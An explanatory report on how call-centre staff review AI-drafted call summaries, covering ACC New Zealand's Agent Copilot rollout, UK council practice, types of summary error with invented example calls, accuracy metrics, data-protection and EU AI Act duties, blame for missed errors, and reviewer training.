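# Staff review of AI-written call summaries in customer service

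## How does a phone call become an AI-written note?

When a customer rings an insurer, a council or a broadband company, the employee who answers usually writes a short note of what the customer wanted, what the employee did and what happens next. The note goes into the customer record, which is the organisation's file on that person. In many call centres, software now writes the first version, called the draft summary, and the employee checks it instead of writing the note. The person who checks the draft is the reviewer, and sign-off is when the reviewer accepts the text and saves it to the record.

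### From audio to customer record

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the country's public injury insurer, described the whole process in a privacy impact assessment before its phone staff began using AI to write call notes. ACC (2025) planned to try Agent Copilot, from the contact-centre software company Genesys, with 30 employees and then extend it to about 300. The assessment describes how the system should work but contains no measurements of how well it worked.

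During the call, the phone system streams the audio to a transcription service, which turns the speech into text and labels each part as the customer's or the employee's. Administrators can add a dictionary of the organisation's own terms and alternative spellings. When the call ends, the software passes the transcript to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. The model need not be recent. For English, ACC names FLAN-T5, an open model that Google released in 2022. The model returns a summary and suggests entries for the reason for contact, the resolution and the wrap-up code, a category label for the call. The employee reads all this on screen, corrects it and uploads it to the customer record. According to Genesys's guide for staff, employees choose the wrap-up code from the suggestions and can rate the summary with a thumbs up or down.

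Other suppliers' products work similarly. According to NiCE's *Automated Summary (AutoSummary)*, the draft usually appears in the employee's notes field 5 to 10 seconds after the call. If nothing has arrived after 60 seconds, the employee types the note by hand. Administrators set the draft's length, between 40 and 250 words. The employee must save the summary to complete the interaction but doesn't have to edit it. Some organisations also fix the draft's structure. An example from ServiceNow, another software supplier, has exactly four sentences, for the primary issue, the steps taken, the resolution and any additional context.

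NiCE prints a sample AI-written draft next to an employee's own note of the same call to show how much easier the draft is to read. It is easier to read, since it spells out a promised callback that the employee wrote as "prms cb". But the content also differs. The employee recorded searching the account and finding no trace of the customer's payment, which the draft leaves out. The draft reports that the customer declined a bill credit, which the employee's note doesn't mention. Without access to the call, nobody can tell which record is better.

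### Why organisations want shorter after-call work

After-call work is whatever an employee must finish between ending one call and taking the next. Genesys' *Metric definitions* gives as examples keying in activity codes, updating customer databases and filling out forms. It counts towards average handle time, the figure by which call centres commonly judge how long their work takes. For incoming calls, the formula in Genesys' *average handle time (AHT)* comes to this:

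Average handle time = (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ number of calls handled

A call might take six minutes of an employee's time, with four minutes of talk, 30 seconds on hold and 90 seconds of after-call work. If a draft summary saves 30 seconds of typing, the total falls by a twelfth. Over a day's calls, that saving shortens queues or lets fewer staff handle the same queue.

ACC expected to save about 30 seconds a call in its contact centre and about a minute among other frontline staff. It also hoped for less time on hold, a smaller bill for its freephone line and less note-taking while the customer is talking. Newcastle City Council's *AWS Contact Centre Services (Amazon Q and Contact Lens)*, a public record of an English council's system, also lists shorter handle time and after-call work among the expected benefits. Airbnb has measured results, rather than forecasts, for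 a tool its engineers built to write notes during the conversation. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of time employees spent writing notes by hand fell from 10% to 3%. Total working time fell by 3%, and by up to 9% in the most complex cases, which pass through three or more employees. The comparison sites already had AI summaries at the end of each conversation, so the 3% reduction in working time is the gain over an older AI tool, not over typing.

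ACC's ethics panel asked when staff would review the drafts and was told they would do it straight after each call, during the time for after-call work. The tool is supposed to shorten that time, so reading the drafts carefully reduces the time saved.

### Who reads the note later

The note's most frequent reader is probably the next employee who deals with the customer. Oracle's *Call Summarization and Call Tagging* describes software that saves call summaries to a customer contact record so that the next person can understand the most recent interaction. Airbnb employees also need notes for compliance and for quality audits. A complaints handler may have to work out from the record what an employee promised months earlier.

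The accuracy of a summary matters more at an organisation like ACC, because its staff decide on people's claims. According to its assessment, an inaccurate summary may inform a decision about a customer. Customers can also ask to see their file and request corrections to any errors.

ACC keeps the recording and the full transcript for 90 days and the AI's original draft for 10 days, but it keeps the note on the claim for 75 years after its last use. If a customer disputes the note in the fourth month, there is no recording or transcript to compare it with, and ACC's system cannot attach a statement of correction to a contact note. ACC rated the remaining risk of using an inaccurate summary as low because of staff review and training, but left the risk of being unable to settle a correction request at high. ACC acknowledges that the old handwritten notes had this problem too, but expects AI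 to make it worse. For most of the time ACC keeps the note, the reviewer's check just after the call will be the only comparison made with the conversation.

### An invented billing call

The kinds of error are easier to see on an example. The following call to a broadband company is invented.

1. The employee answers and asks how to help.
2. The customer gives her name as Ms Reid and says that her October bill is fifteen pounds higher than usual.
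3. The employee says that the rise comes from a sports channel.
4. Ms Reid says that her son ordered it by mistake and that nobody watches it.
5. The employee says that the channel is now off her account.
6. Ms Reid says that she has lost her job and cannot pay the whole bill on time.
7. The employee promises to make a note of that.
8. Ms Reid asks for the extra charge back.
9. The employee says that the billing team decides on refunds, offers to ask them, and says that they will ring her with a decision by Friday.
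10. Ms Reid thanks the employee and says goodbye.

A fabrication is a statement in the summary that nothing in the call supports. An omission is a fact that belongs in the record but is missing from the summary. A distortion is a fact from the call reported wrongly, for instance with the wrong speaker, amount or degree of certainty. A transcription error happens earlier, when speech recognition gets words wrong and the language model then summarises the incorrect transcript correctly. In the summary it looks like any other distortion, but a reviewer needs different evidence to find it.

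Summaries of conversations can also contain errors that summaries of news articles do not, because several people speak in turn and the summary has to retell it all in the third person. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) classified these errors into five types at the level of speakers and turns and five within a single turn. The table applies each type to Ms Reid's call and matches it to fabrication, omission or distortion.

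| Type in DIAL-SUMMER | Meaning | Possible result in a draft of this call | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Turns in the wrong order | Ms Reid asks for a refund before she learns the cause | Distortion |
| Missed turn | A whole turn is absent | Nothing about the lost job | Omission |
| Speaker misattribution | Speakers swapped | Ms Reid offers to ask the billing team | Distortion |
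| Speaker identity bias | An assumption about who a speaker is | "An elderly customer" | Fabrication |
| Viewpoint distortion | A speaker's claim given as fact | "The channel is off the account" | Distortion |
| Wrong linking | Real details joined wrongly | The billing team will remove the channel by Friday | Distortion |
| Changed meaning | A changed word or phrase alters the sense | "Agreed to refund" in place of "offered to ask" | Distortion |
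| Extrinsic conversation | Something nobody said | A request for paperless bills | Fabrication |
| Extrinsic context | An added reason or explanation | Ms Reid wants the money for her rent | Fabrication |
| Missed conversation | Any detail is absent | Nothing about nobody watching the channel | Omission |

Ramnath and colleagues group the types differently. They count the two "missed" types as incompleteness and nearly everything else as hallucination, which covers both fabrication and distortion. They leave viewpoint distortion out of both groups because they consider it subjective and mostly harmless in casual talk, though a problem in settings such as a customer's call to a bank. A call about a broadband bill is similar. If the channel is still on Ms Reid's account in November, it matters whether the note records that the channel was gone or only that the employee said it was.

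Omission is the least settled category. Under the strictest reading of "missed conversation", the draft would be wrong to leave out that nobody watches the channel, but hardly any useful summary could meet that standard. Ramnath and colleagues concede that what a summary needs depends on who will use it. The lost job clearly belonged in the draft, since the employee promised to note it.

Now suppose that the software produces this five-sentence draft, also invented, with one error of each kind.

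| Draft sentence | Fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ms Reid said that her October bill was £50 higher than usual. | Transcription error: she said fifteen | The recording, the reviewer's memory or the bill itself |
| 2. She said that her son had ordered a sports channel by mistake, and the employee said that it was now off her account. | None | |
| 3. The employee agreed to refund the extra charge. | Distortion: the employee only offered to ask | The draft alone, because sentence 4 contradicts it |
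| 4. The employee said that the billing team would ring her by Friday with a decision on the refund. | None | |
| 5. Ms Reid asked to switch to paperless bills. | Fabrication | The call or the transcript |
| (No sentence) | Omission: she has lost her job and cannot pay on time | The call or the transcript |

Someone who reads just the draft can spot only the distortion, and cannot tell whether sentence 3 or sentence 4 is wrong. If the model had left out sentence 4, sentence 3 would have seemed fine. The request for paperless bills seems plausible because customers do ask for them. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to remember line 6 and notice that it is missing. In the text chats between people and AI assistants that Ramnath and colleagues studied, the missed turns were mostly in the middle of the conversation, while invented additions were concentrated at the end of the summary. The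 pattern may differ for phone calls.

The £50 is also hard to catch, because a conscientious reviewer who checks the draft against the transcript will find £50 there too. Speech recognition seems to be worse at amounts than at other words. Its usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted divided by the number of words actually spoken. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates of 6.03% and 4.93% for two systems with a separate speech-recognition stage, but error rates of 13.01% and 12.61% on spoken amounts. A third system, which handles speech within a single model, did better on both measures (1.47% and 2.86%), but its error rate was still about twice as high on amounts. The gap between amounts and other words matters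 more than the exact percentages, which will not carry over to an English billing line because all the recordings came from one speaker in simulated Spanish calls and the research took place at a freight technology company.

Speaker labels can also be wrong. *Speaker Tagging Correction With Non-Autoregressive Language Models* (2024) describes transcripts in which the wrong label covers a few words at the edge of a turn or an entire paragraph. The causes it lists include background noise and a wrong estimate of the number of speakers. If line 9 were mislabelled in this way, the transcript would show Ms Reid offering to ask the billing team, however good the language model is. Transcription errors also affect some callers more than others. Newcastle City Council sees a particular risk for people who have speech impairments or strong accents, or whose first language is not English.

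### Counting edits and counting catches

Suppose Ms Reid's reviewer notices the contradiction, deletes sentence 3 and saves the rest. The saved summary is still faulty, even though the reviewer edited the draft. Describing such cases across a whole call centre requires three separate rates.

Suppose the company produces 100 drafts in a day and 20 of them contain at least one fault (these figures are invented too). Reviewers change 30 drafts. Of those, 20 have no faults, and reviewers only reword them. The other 10 are faulty. Reviewers fully fix 8 of them and partly fix 2, including Ms Reid's.

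- The edit rate is the share of all drafts that reviewers change before saving: 30 of 100, or 30%.
- The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts whose faults the reviewer corrects: 8 of 20, or 40%. Ms Reid's draft does not count as a catch, since three of its four faults survive.
- The residual error rate is the share of saved summaries that are still faulty after review: 12 of 100, or 12%. Ten of these are faulty drafts that nobody touched, and two are the half-corrected ones.

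As long as reviewers put no new faults into sound drafts, the last two rates are tied together:

Residual error rate = share of drafts with a fault × (1 − catch rate) = 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

The formula does not include the edit rate. If reviewers reworded another 30 sound drafts, the edit rate would double to 60%, but the customer records would be no more accurate. Wu and colleagues had this problem at Airbnb, where the system logs each line before and after an employee edits it. Some edits reflected personal preference or the needs of one case, so the company had a language model check the edited lines and people review a sample of them before it used them for training.

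The edit rate is popular partly because software can compute it from two versions of a text, as long as someone keeps both. ACC keeps the original draft for only ten days. To measure the catch rate, someone has to find out which drafts contained errors by checking them against the call recording while it still exists.

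## What must staff check before saving a summary, and who answers for errors?

The published rules on reviewing AI-written call notes are short. Employees must read the draft, correct any errors and only then save it to the customer record. If a mistake gets through, they may have to explain it to a manager, but data protection law holds the organisation responsible to the customer. New Zealand's ACC has published an unusually full account of what it asks of its staff and how it planned to check whether they do it.

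### The duty to check at ACC

ACC explains that staff using Agent Copilot review their contact notes instead of writing them. Before uploading a summary, they must make sure that it reflects the discussion accurately, and they should look out for bias. An employee who is unsure whether the software has interpreted a customer's te reo Māori (the Māori language) correctly can ask for a second person to review the summary. ACC does not use the tool on its phone lines for sensitive claims.

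ACC wrote no separate standard for AI-drafted notes. When its ethics panel asked what standard a summary had to meet before staff could upload it, the project team replied that staff were already trained in what ACC expected and that the same standard would still apply. That makes sense for the finished note, because the next reader needs the same information whoever wrote it. But a standard for writing notes doesn't cover how to check them. An employee who writes up Ms Reid's call from memory is unlikely to add a request for paperless bills that she never made, so a standard from before AI is unlikely to cover that kind of error.

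The panel also worried that staff might pay less attention during a call if they knew software would write the summary. The project team answered that staff often have to do several things at once and that the tool would let them engage more with the customer. Both could be right. An employee who isn't typing may well listen better, but will have no notes of their own to check the draft against.

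Customers can ask ACC not to use the AI summary. The employee then writes the note instead, although the software still processes the call. Customers can only ask for this if they know about the software. The ethics panel and the privacy assessment both recommended telling them during the call, but the business area decided not to, and ACC relies on its website instead. The February 2025 version of ACC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* promises customers constant human oversight of AI output and mentions shorter waiting times, but it does not mention call summaries. Some customers would probably want to be told. In a survey that Westpac NZ, a bank, published when it launched an AI tool for customer conversations, 45% of respondents were comfortable with their bank using AI to support contact-centre staff and 31% were uncomfortable.

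### How ACC planned to judge the tool

ACC planned to run a lab test, then the trial with 30 staff, then the wider contact-centre rollout, and later to add other teams that deal with injured people's recovery. It intended the early stages to expose privacy risks while few people were using the software. The assessment sets no accuracy level that the drafts or saved notes had to reach before the next stage could begin.

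ACC planned to judge whether the summaries worked by comparing average handle time and after-call work, which Genesys's dashboards already display, with the figures from before the rollout. It also wanted to know how quickly new staff became competent. Its plans for measuring quality were less specific. Contact-centre staff already had monthly call reviews, and ACC said it would monitor the quality of their summaries over time and could compare them with older notes.

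The assessment rates each privacy risk before and after ACC's safeguards. Four of the ratings concern the accuracy of summaries.

| Risk | Rating without safeguards | Main safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inaccurate summary informs a decision about a customer | Medium | Staff review; telling staff to check every draft thoroughly | Low |
| Staff become complacent and stop checking thoroughly | Medium | Education about complacency; random checks of at least two calls per employee a month | Low |
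| The software gets another language wrong, such as te reo Māori | Medium | Staff review; education; a second review on request; new words in the dictionary | Low |
| ACC cannot tell whether to grant a request for a correction | High | Staff review; keeping transcripts for 90 days and drafts for 10 | High |

The low rating for inaccurate summaries assumes that staff check every draft. If they stop, ACC's remaining safeguards are the education and the random checks, and two calls a month is a small sample. At the invented broadband company, 12% of saved summaries were still faulty after review. If a manager checked two of an employee's calls at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty summary would be 1 − 0.88², or about 23%. That figure assumes that the manager compares each summary with the recording, which ACC doesn't specify.

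An appendix to the assessment lists eleven further controls and names a person responsible for each. One person checks training records every month. Another goes through user feedback once a year and reviews the product as needed, including how well the existing controls work. None of the eleven controls includes an accuracy target or a count of the errors that reviewers miss.

ACC does not appear to have published results from the rollout. In *Comprehensive Inquiry into the Use, Deployment, Governance, and Future Plans*, Jones (2025) used New Zealand's freedom-of-information law to request evaluations of ACC's AI trials, including error rates, and its logs of AI incidents. The website hosting the request later marked ACC's answer as long overdue. The delay is weak evidence about the results, since Jones asked 27 questions at once, many with several parts.

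In *Agent Co-Pilot AI Summarization Reporting* (2025), an online discussion, a Genesys product manager announced that the dashboard would soon include figures on summaries and wrap-up codes, so that customers could see how much staff used the summaries and what feedback they gave. These figures cannot replace an accuracy check, because the dashboard would presumably count a faulty draft as used if an employee accepted it without noticing the fault.

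A different ACC tool shows how records of conversations can feed into decisions about people's compensation. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reported that ACC uses a language model to search for people whose weekly compensation it might be able to suspend. The model reads medical notes, letters and transcripts of check-in calls between claimants and case managers. It had flagged more than 2,100 claims for human review since June 2026. In the trial, clinical advisers recommended suspension for 23.5% of claims with the tool, compared with about 15% when staff reviewed claims manually. ACC says the tool only flags cases and people decide.

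If the model reads contact-centre summaries, which Bradley doesn't report, an error that a reviewer missed after a three-minute call could help put someone's income under review, and the person checking the flagged claim might not know where the error came from. ACC itself lists staff relying too much on the tool as a risk.

### Rules at other organisations

According to its August 2026 record, Newcastle City Council also has staff review all outputs of its contact-centre AI and treat them as advice, and staff remain responsible for verification and for any action they take. The council relies on the supplier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to test how well the models perform and does not assess this itself. AWS also manages and updates the model versions without showing them to the council. It could therefore replace the summarising model with one that makes different mistakes, and the staff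 checking the drafts might not know.

The council lists testing and monitoring among its safeguards, and it may well test the whole system in ways the record doesn't describe. It also names over-reliance on the AI's output as a risk. But its claim that staff review "all outputs" is hard to take literally. Supervisors use the system's analysis of calls to choose which ones to review for quality, which would be unnecessary if someone already reviewed everything.

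Bath and North East Somerset Council, also in England, makes a similar promise for software from Zoom. The council states in its *Use of AI Technologies* that Zoom can generate a summary after a call for staff to review, and that a council officer reviews all AI-generated content before anyone uses it. The council adds that "a human is always accountable" but doesn't say who. It could be the employee who took the call, the manager who bought the software or the senior officer in charge of the service. The council plans to monitor customer satisfaction and call handling times for the contact centre.

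Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax department, has published a list of its AI uses that includes Genesys Agent Assist, which writes summaries for post-call notes. The entry gives no rule for checking the summaries. In a passage about analytics and predictive models, the department does promise human oversight and human decisions for its machine-learning algorithms. Internal policy may require staff to review call notes, but the public list doesn't.

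Companies tend to publish the time they saved. Genesys' *Reducing agents' cognitive workloads* credits Newcastle Greater Mutual Group, an Australian lender that uses the same product as ACC, with cutting average handle time by 50 seconds. *Tower cuts customer call time with AI-enabled contact centre* (Libatique, 2026) reports that the insurer Tower shortened its average call by 2 minutes and 38 seconds within seven months. Tower's figure covers its whole new phone platform, so the share due to any one feature is unknown. The companies and the supplier reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show whether the notes became less accurate.

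### Three ways for a draft to reach the record

A rule that staff must review drafts is easier to follow when the software makes them stop and act on the text. Products handle this differently.

| Design | What the employee has to do | What a saved summary proves |
|---|---|---|
| Saved only if approved | Paste, upload or accept the text | Someone chose to put it in the record |
| Saved unless changed | Finish the call as usual | Nobody changed or removed the text |
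| Saved without review | Nothing | The software produced it |

ACC's process requires an employee to approve the summary. The employee edits it in Genesys and then pastes it into a separate system that holds the customer record. The pasting step exists partly because the systems are not connected. If ACC later connected them to transfer the text automatically, staff would save a few more seconds but would no longer have to handle the text themselves. Pasting does not prove that the employee checked the summary, because they can paste it without reading it.

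NiCE's AutoSummary is closer to a system that saves the text unless an employee changes it. Employees must press save to finish the call, so pressing it is weak evidence that they agree with the text. A manager who later looks at an unedited summary cannot tell whether the employee read it and found it correct or saved it without reading it carefully.

Some text is stored without any review. At Newcastle, Amazon's Contact Lens software produces transcripts and analyses after the call, which stay in the council's storage for up to 12 months. At ACC, Genesys keeps the original draft for ten days, whatever the employee does with it. An unchecked draft does little harm if nobody relies on it and it is soon deleted. The risk is greater when the software saves an unchecked summary as the official account of the call.

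Bath and North East Somerset's promise of review before use is compatible with any of these designs. Software could store a summary unchecked for six months before an officer reviewed it and acted on it. But that officer would probably not have heard the call. They might spot a contradiction like the one about Ms Reid's refund, but they would have no reason to doubt that she had asked for paperless bills. Review protects customers far better if the person who took the call does it while they still remember the conversation.

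### What the law requires on accuracy

The UK GDPR and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the main data protection laws in Britain and the EU, both make the controller responsible for the accuracy of personal data. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data. Bath and North East Somerset describes itself as the controller and its AI suppliers as processors, which handle the data on its behalf. Newcastle also describes AWS as a processor. An employee who reviews a summary as part of their job acts for the controller and doesn't become one.

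Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and be able to show that it complies. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as data that is incorrect or misleading about any matter of fact.

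Ms Reid could use these rights to challenge most of the faults in her summary. The £50 is incorrect, she never asked for paperless bills, and the employee did not agree to a refund. She could also ask the company to add that she has lost her job and cannot pay on time, because a record about her bill is incomplete without that. The sentence about the sports channel is accurate even if the channel is still on her account, because it reports only what the employee said. A reviewer therefore needs to check who said what and how certain it was, as well as the names and amounts.

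The law requires reasonable steps but doesn't require every note to be perfect. Having the employee check each draft is plausibly one such step, especially for a routine call. Whether it is enough depends on what the organisation uses the note for and how well the check works. An organisation that has measured how many errors its reviewers miss can better demonstrate compliance than one that has only a written policy that reviewers should be careful.

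Privacy principle 8 of New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps, before using or disclosing information, to make sure it is accurate, up to date, complete, relevant and not misleading. In its assessment, ACC describes the principle more strictly, as a duty to ensure accuracy. The timing of these steps matters because ACC keeps its contact notes for decades. A check straight after the call may be enough for a callback the following week, but ACC may have to do more before a decision about someone's compensation years later, such as asking the person whether the note is right.

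Principle 7 lets people ask for a correction. If the organisation refuses, they can ask it to attach a statement of the correction they wanted. ACC cannot attach such statements to contact notes, and it records this as a possible legal problem. People also need to see the text before they can dispute it. ACC recognised that someone who asked for all the information it held about them would probably not receive the call transcript or the AI's draft, even while both still existed. They could ask for these specifically, and ACC planned to tell staff who handle such requests where to find them.

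### Does the EU's rule on human oversight apply?

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight probably don't apply to ordinary call summaries, because they cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

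An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, and classifying emergency calls. Writing a note about a broadband bill isn't on the list. Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later human assessment, as long as they don't materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

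The answer could change with how the summary is used. If a benefits office in an EU country used software to summarise claimants' calls and pick out signs that they might no longer qualify, that would be much closer to the listed uses than a plain account of the conversation. ACC's tool for finding claims to suspend would raise the same question if an EU authority used it. An organisation that starts with simple call notes and later uses them in decisions about people would need to recheck the classification.

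Call-centre software may also be high-risk because the annex covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Newcastle's system gives supervisors indicators for quality and compliance and helps them decide whom to coach. The council is outside the EU, but an EU employer with a similar system would have to consider whether the annex covers it. If it does, a human-oversight rule could protect employees when software assesses their work, but not customers when it summarises their calls.

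ACC expected any duties under the Act to fall on Genesys if Genesys offered its products in the EU. It planned to review its own use of Agent Copilot if those duties changed how the tool worked. Where Article 14 applies, it puts duties on suppliers and employers and doesn't make the individual reviewer legally liable for the system's mistakes.

### Who gets the blame for a missed error?

A company that is legally responsible for an error can still blame an employee for it. It can apologise to Ms Reid, correct her record and then mark down the employee who saved the summary. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the person closest to it, even when that person had little control over what went wrong. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to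 protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had handed control back to the pilots. Public accounts of both accidents put much of the blame on the operators. Elish argues that the design of the system, and the position it left people in, get too little attention, though she doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes.

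Parts of this fit call summaries well. A Newcastle employee has to verify the output of a model they didn't choose and whose version the council cannot see. Managers decide how many calls the employee takes and how long after-call work may last. ACC's assessment makes staff who use the tool responsible for the accuracy of whatever they move into the customer record. It assigns the remaining privacy risks to two parts of the organisation, Service Delivery and Technology & Data, and makes the product owner responsible for investigating major incidents. But when a single note is wrong, the employee is probably the easiest person to identify.

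A later reader may not know that AI helped write a note. The ethics panel asked whether staff would mark such notes as partly written by AI, and the project team answered only that this was important to discuss and consider. If a note is unmarked, anything the AI fabricated looks like something the employee made up.

The obvious reply to Elish is that somebody has to check the draft, and the employee who heard the call is the best person to do it. The employee knows that Ms Reid said fifteen and that she mentioned losing her job, while a manager would have to play the recording to find out. The employee also has more control than the people in Elish's cases. The pilots had a few minutes in an emergency they had hardly practised for, whereas the employee has a short text about a conversation that has just ended, and can correct it or replace it. Employees answered for the whole note before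 AI, so it's hard to see why they should answer for none of it now.

I find this reply convincing as a reason to give the employee the job.

It is a weaker reason to blame the employee for every missed error. To catch an error, the employee has to remember the call, have enough time to read the draft and have some way to settle doubts. ACC gives staff access to their own calls, which helps them settle doubts, but looking something up takes time that the tool is supposed to save.

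In the formula for the residual error rate, reviewers can improve only the catch rate. To halve the invented broadband company's residual error rate from 12% to 6% by themselves, they would have to raise their catch rate from 40% to 70%. The company could get the same result by choosing software that halved the share of faulty drafts, even if the catch rate stayed at 40%. It also influences the catch rate through the time and tools it gives reviewers.

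It would be fair to ask Ms Reid's reviewer why they left out the lost job, since they had promised to make a note of it. But if hundreds of reviewers miss the same kind of error every month, correcting each reviewer separately probably won't solve the problem, and the people who chose the software and set the working conditions should have to explain it.

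## What are staff taught, and does short training help them find errors?

ACC and Newcastle City Council train staff before giving them access to their AI tools. Neither states how long the training lasts, what score counts as a pass or when staff must repeat it. No published trial appears to have tested whether a call-centre training module helps staff find errors in summaries. The nearest evidence comes from trials with doctors and experiments in which members of the public talk to a chatbot.

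### What ACC and Newcastle teach

ACC's training for Agent Copilot covers how the tool works, how to review a summary, what ACC expects of staff and where to get support. Staff also learn about complacency, translation errors and possible bias in the drafts. These are sensible topics, but ACC doesn't describe how it teaches them. The review training could be one slide telling staff to read carefully, or an hour spent correcting faulty drafts.

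ACC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) also requires everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors, to complete general training modules on generative AI. Ignoring the policy may breach ACC's code of conduct. The accompanying guidelines tell staff to check AI drafts for accuracy and bias, and to verify independently any facts the software gives them. The examples are office documents, such as operating procedures and survey questions, not notes of phone calls. An employee can verify a figure in an AI summary of a published report by opening the report, but checking a call note means relying on memory or going back to the call.

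ACC's ethics panel was already worried about careless review before Agent Copilot, when it considered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The panel saw a risk that users wouldn't recognise why they had to review the output, and ACC (2024) replied that training would reinforce the rule. The first 25 testers had found some features useful but had also received many odd or inaccurate results. ACC put some of these down to users who needed more training in writing prompts, the instructions typed for the model. Training in prompts can't help with call summaries, because the summary is drafted automatically, so the remaining skill to teach is checking the draft.

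ACC tracks who has finished the general training. The policy's owner compares the number of completed modules with a target, and checks compliance through attestations, monitoring tools and audits. ACC's monthly check of training records for Agent Copilot is meant to show whether staff understand their AI roles and responsibilities. Managers attest every quarter that they understand those roles, and ACC plans to verify this through assessments. Employees who know who is responsible for a summary may still miss a fabrication in it.

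The action plan includes continuing education for new users, and ACC would revise the training if its approach to AI changed. The plan gives no schedule for existing users to repeat the training. ACC also expects new starters to need less training before they take real calls, because Agent Copilot suggests answers from ACC's guidance while the customer is talking. This could make reviewing harder, because new starters who have relied on the suggestions may be less able than experienced staff to notice when a draft describes something ACC would never do.

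Newcastle City Council gives less detail about its training. Staff complete training in the system, data protection and responsible AI use before they get access. The council counts this training among its safeguards against inaccurate transcripts and over-reliance on the software. It is unclear whether staff ever practise on a faulty transcript or summary.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's rule on AI literacy, Article 4, covers ordinary call summaries, though its rules on human oversight probably don't. AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly and recognise its risks. The rule applies to suppliers and to organisations that use AI, whatever the system's risk class, so a broadband company in Ireland whose staff review AI-written summaries would have to comply.

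The EU relaxed this duty in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the amendments on 24 July, to take effect three days later.

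Training is still compulsory. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU governments had wanted a purely voluntary provision and the European Parliament a more prescriptive one. The final text requires an organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result, which lawyers call an obligation of means. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* (2026) advises employers to document their training and awareness programmes, and says they needn't certify each person's competence.

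The Irish company could probably satisfy Article 4, the AI-literacy rule, with a reasonable training module and a list of who had completed it. It wouldn't have to show that anyone had become better at finding errors, so a call centre can comply without learning whether its training works. That is understandable, because the law covers every kind of AI system and every size of employer, and no single test would suit them all.

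### What a knowledge check can show

A knowledge check is a short test at the end of a training module. Neither ACC nor Newcastle describes one for reviewing summaries. Here is an invented question of the kind that software can mark automatically:

> What must you do before saving an AI-written summary to the customer record?
>
> A. Nothing, because the software has already checked it.
> B. Compare it with what you remember of the call and correct any errors.
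> C. Read it aloud to the customer.
> D. Delete it and write your own note.

The answer is B, and most people could choose it without taking the course. The question is still somewhat useful, because anyone who answers A has misunderstood the job and needs help before working on a customer's record. But a correct answer shows only that the employee knows the rule, not that they can find a wrong date in a fluent paragraph. To test that skill, a question has to include such a paragraph.

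The second invented question does this. The employee gets a transcript, retold here line by line, and a draft summary.

1. Mr Hale says that his broadband has dropped out every evening since Sunday.
2. The employee runs a line test and says that the fault is outside the house.
3. The employee offers an engineer's visit on 14 May.
4. Mr Hale says that he can't do that day and asks for 16 May.
5. The employee books 16 May, between 8am and 1pm.
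6. Mr Hale says that his mother will be at home but is deaf and won't hear the doorbell, so the engineer should text her on arrival.
7. The employee promises to put that on the booking.
8. The employee says that the visit is free unless the engineer finds a fault in the customer's own wiring.

> **Draft summary:** Mr Hale reported that his broadband had dropped out every evening since Sunday. A line test showed a fault outside the house. The employee booked an engineer for 14 May between 8am and 1pm, and told Mr Hale that the visit would be free.
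>
> **Task:** Correct the draft so that it is ready to save. Leave anything that is already right.

A trainer could mark the answer as follows.

| Part of the draft | Correct response | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband dropping out since Sunday | Leave it | None |
| Fault outside the house | Leave it | None |
| Visit on 14 May | Change to 16 May | Distortion |
| Visit free | Add the condition about the customer's own wiring | Distortion |
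| No mention of Mr Hale's mother | Add that she is deaf and the engineer should text her | Omission |

An employee who looks for the date in the transcript will find 14 May in line 3. If they stop reading there, they will leave the wrong date in the summary, and nobody will be at Mr Hale's home to let the engineer in. The two correct statements are needed because without them someone could do well by rewriting every sentence, which would take too long on a real shift and could introduce new mistakes. A fuller test would include some drafts with no faults, so that employees also had to decide when to leave a draft alone.

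One faulty draft is too few to judge a reviewer. Suppose one reviewer fixes 40% of faulty drafts, the catch rate at the invented broadband company, and another fixes 90%. The weaker reviewer has a 40% chance of passing a test with one faulty draft. If the test has five faulty drafts and reviewers must fully correct at least four, the weaker reviewer's chance of passing falls to about 9%, while the stronger reviewer's is about 92%. These figures assume that the drafts are equally difficult and that success on one doesn't affect the next, but even a rough version of the five-draft test would separate the two reviewers much better than a single draft could.

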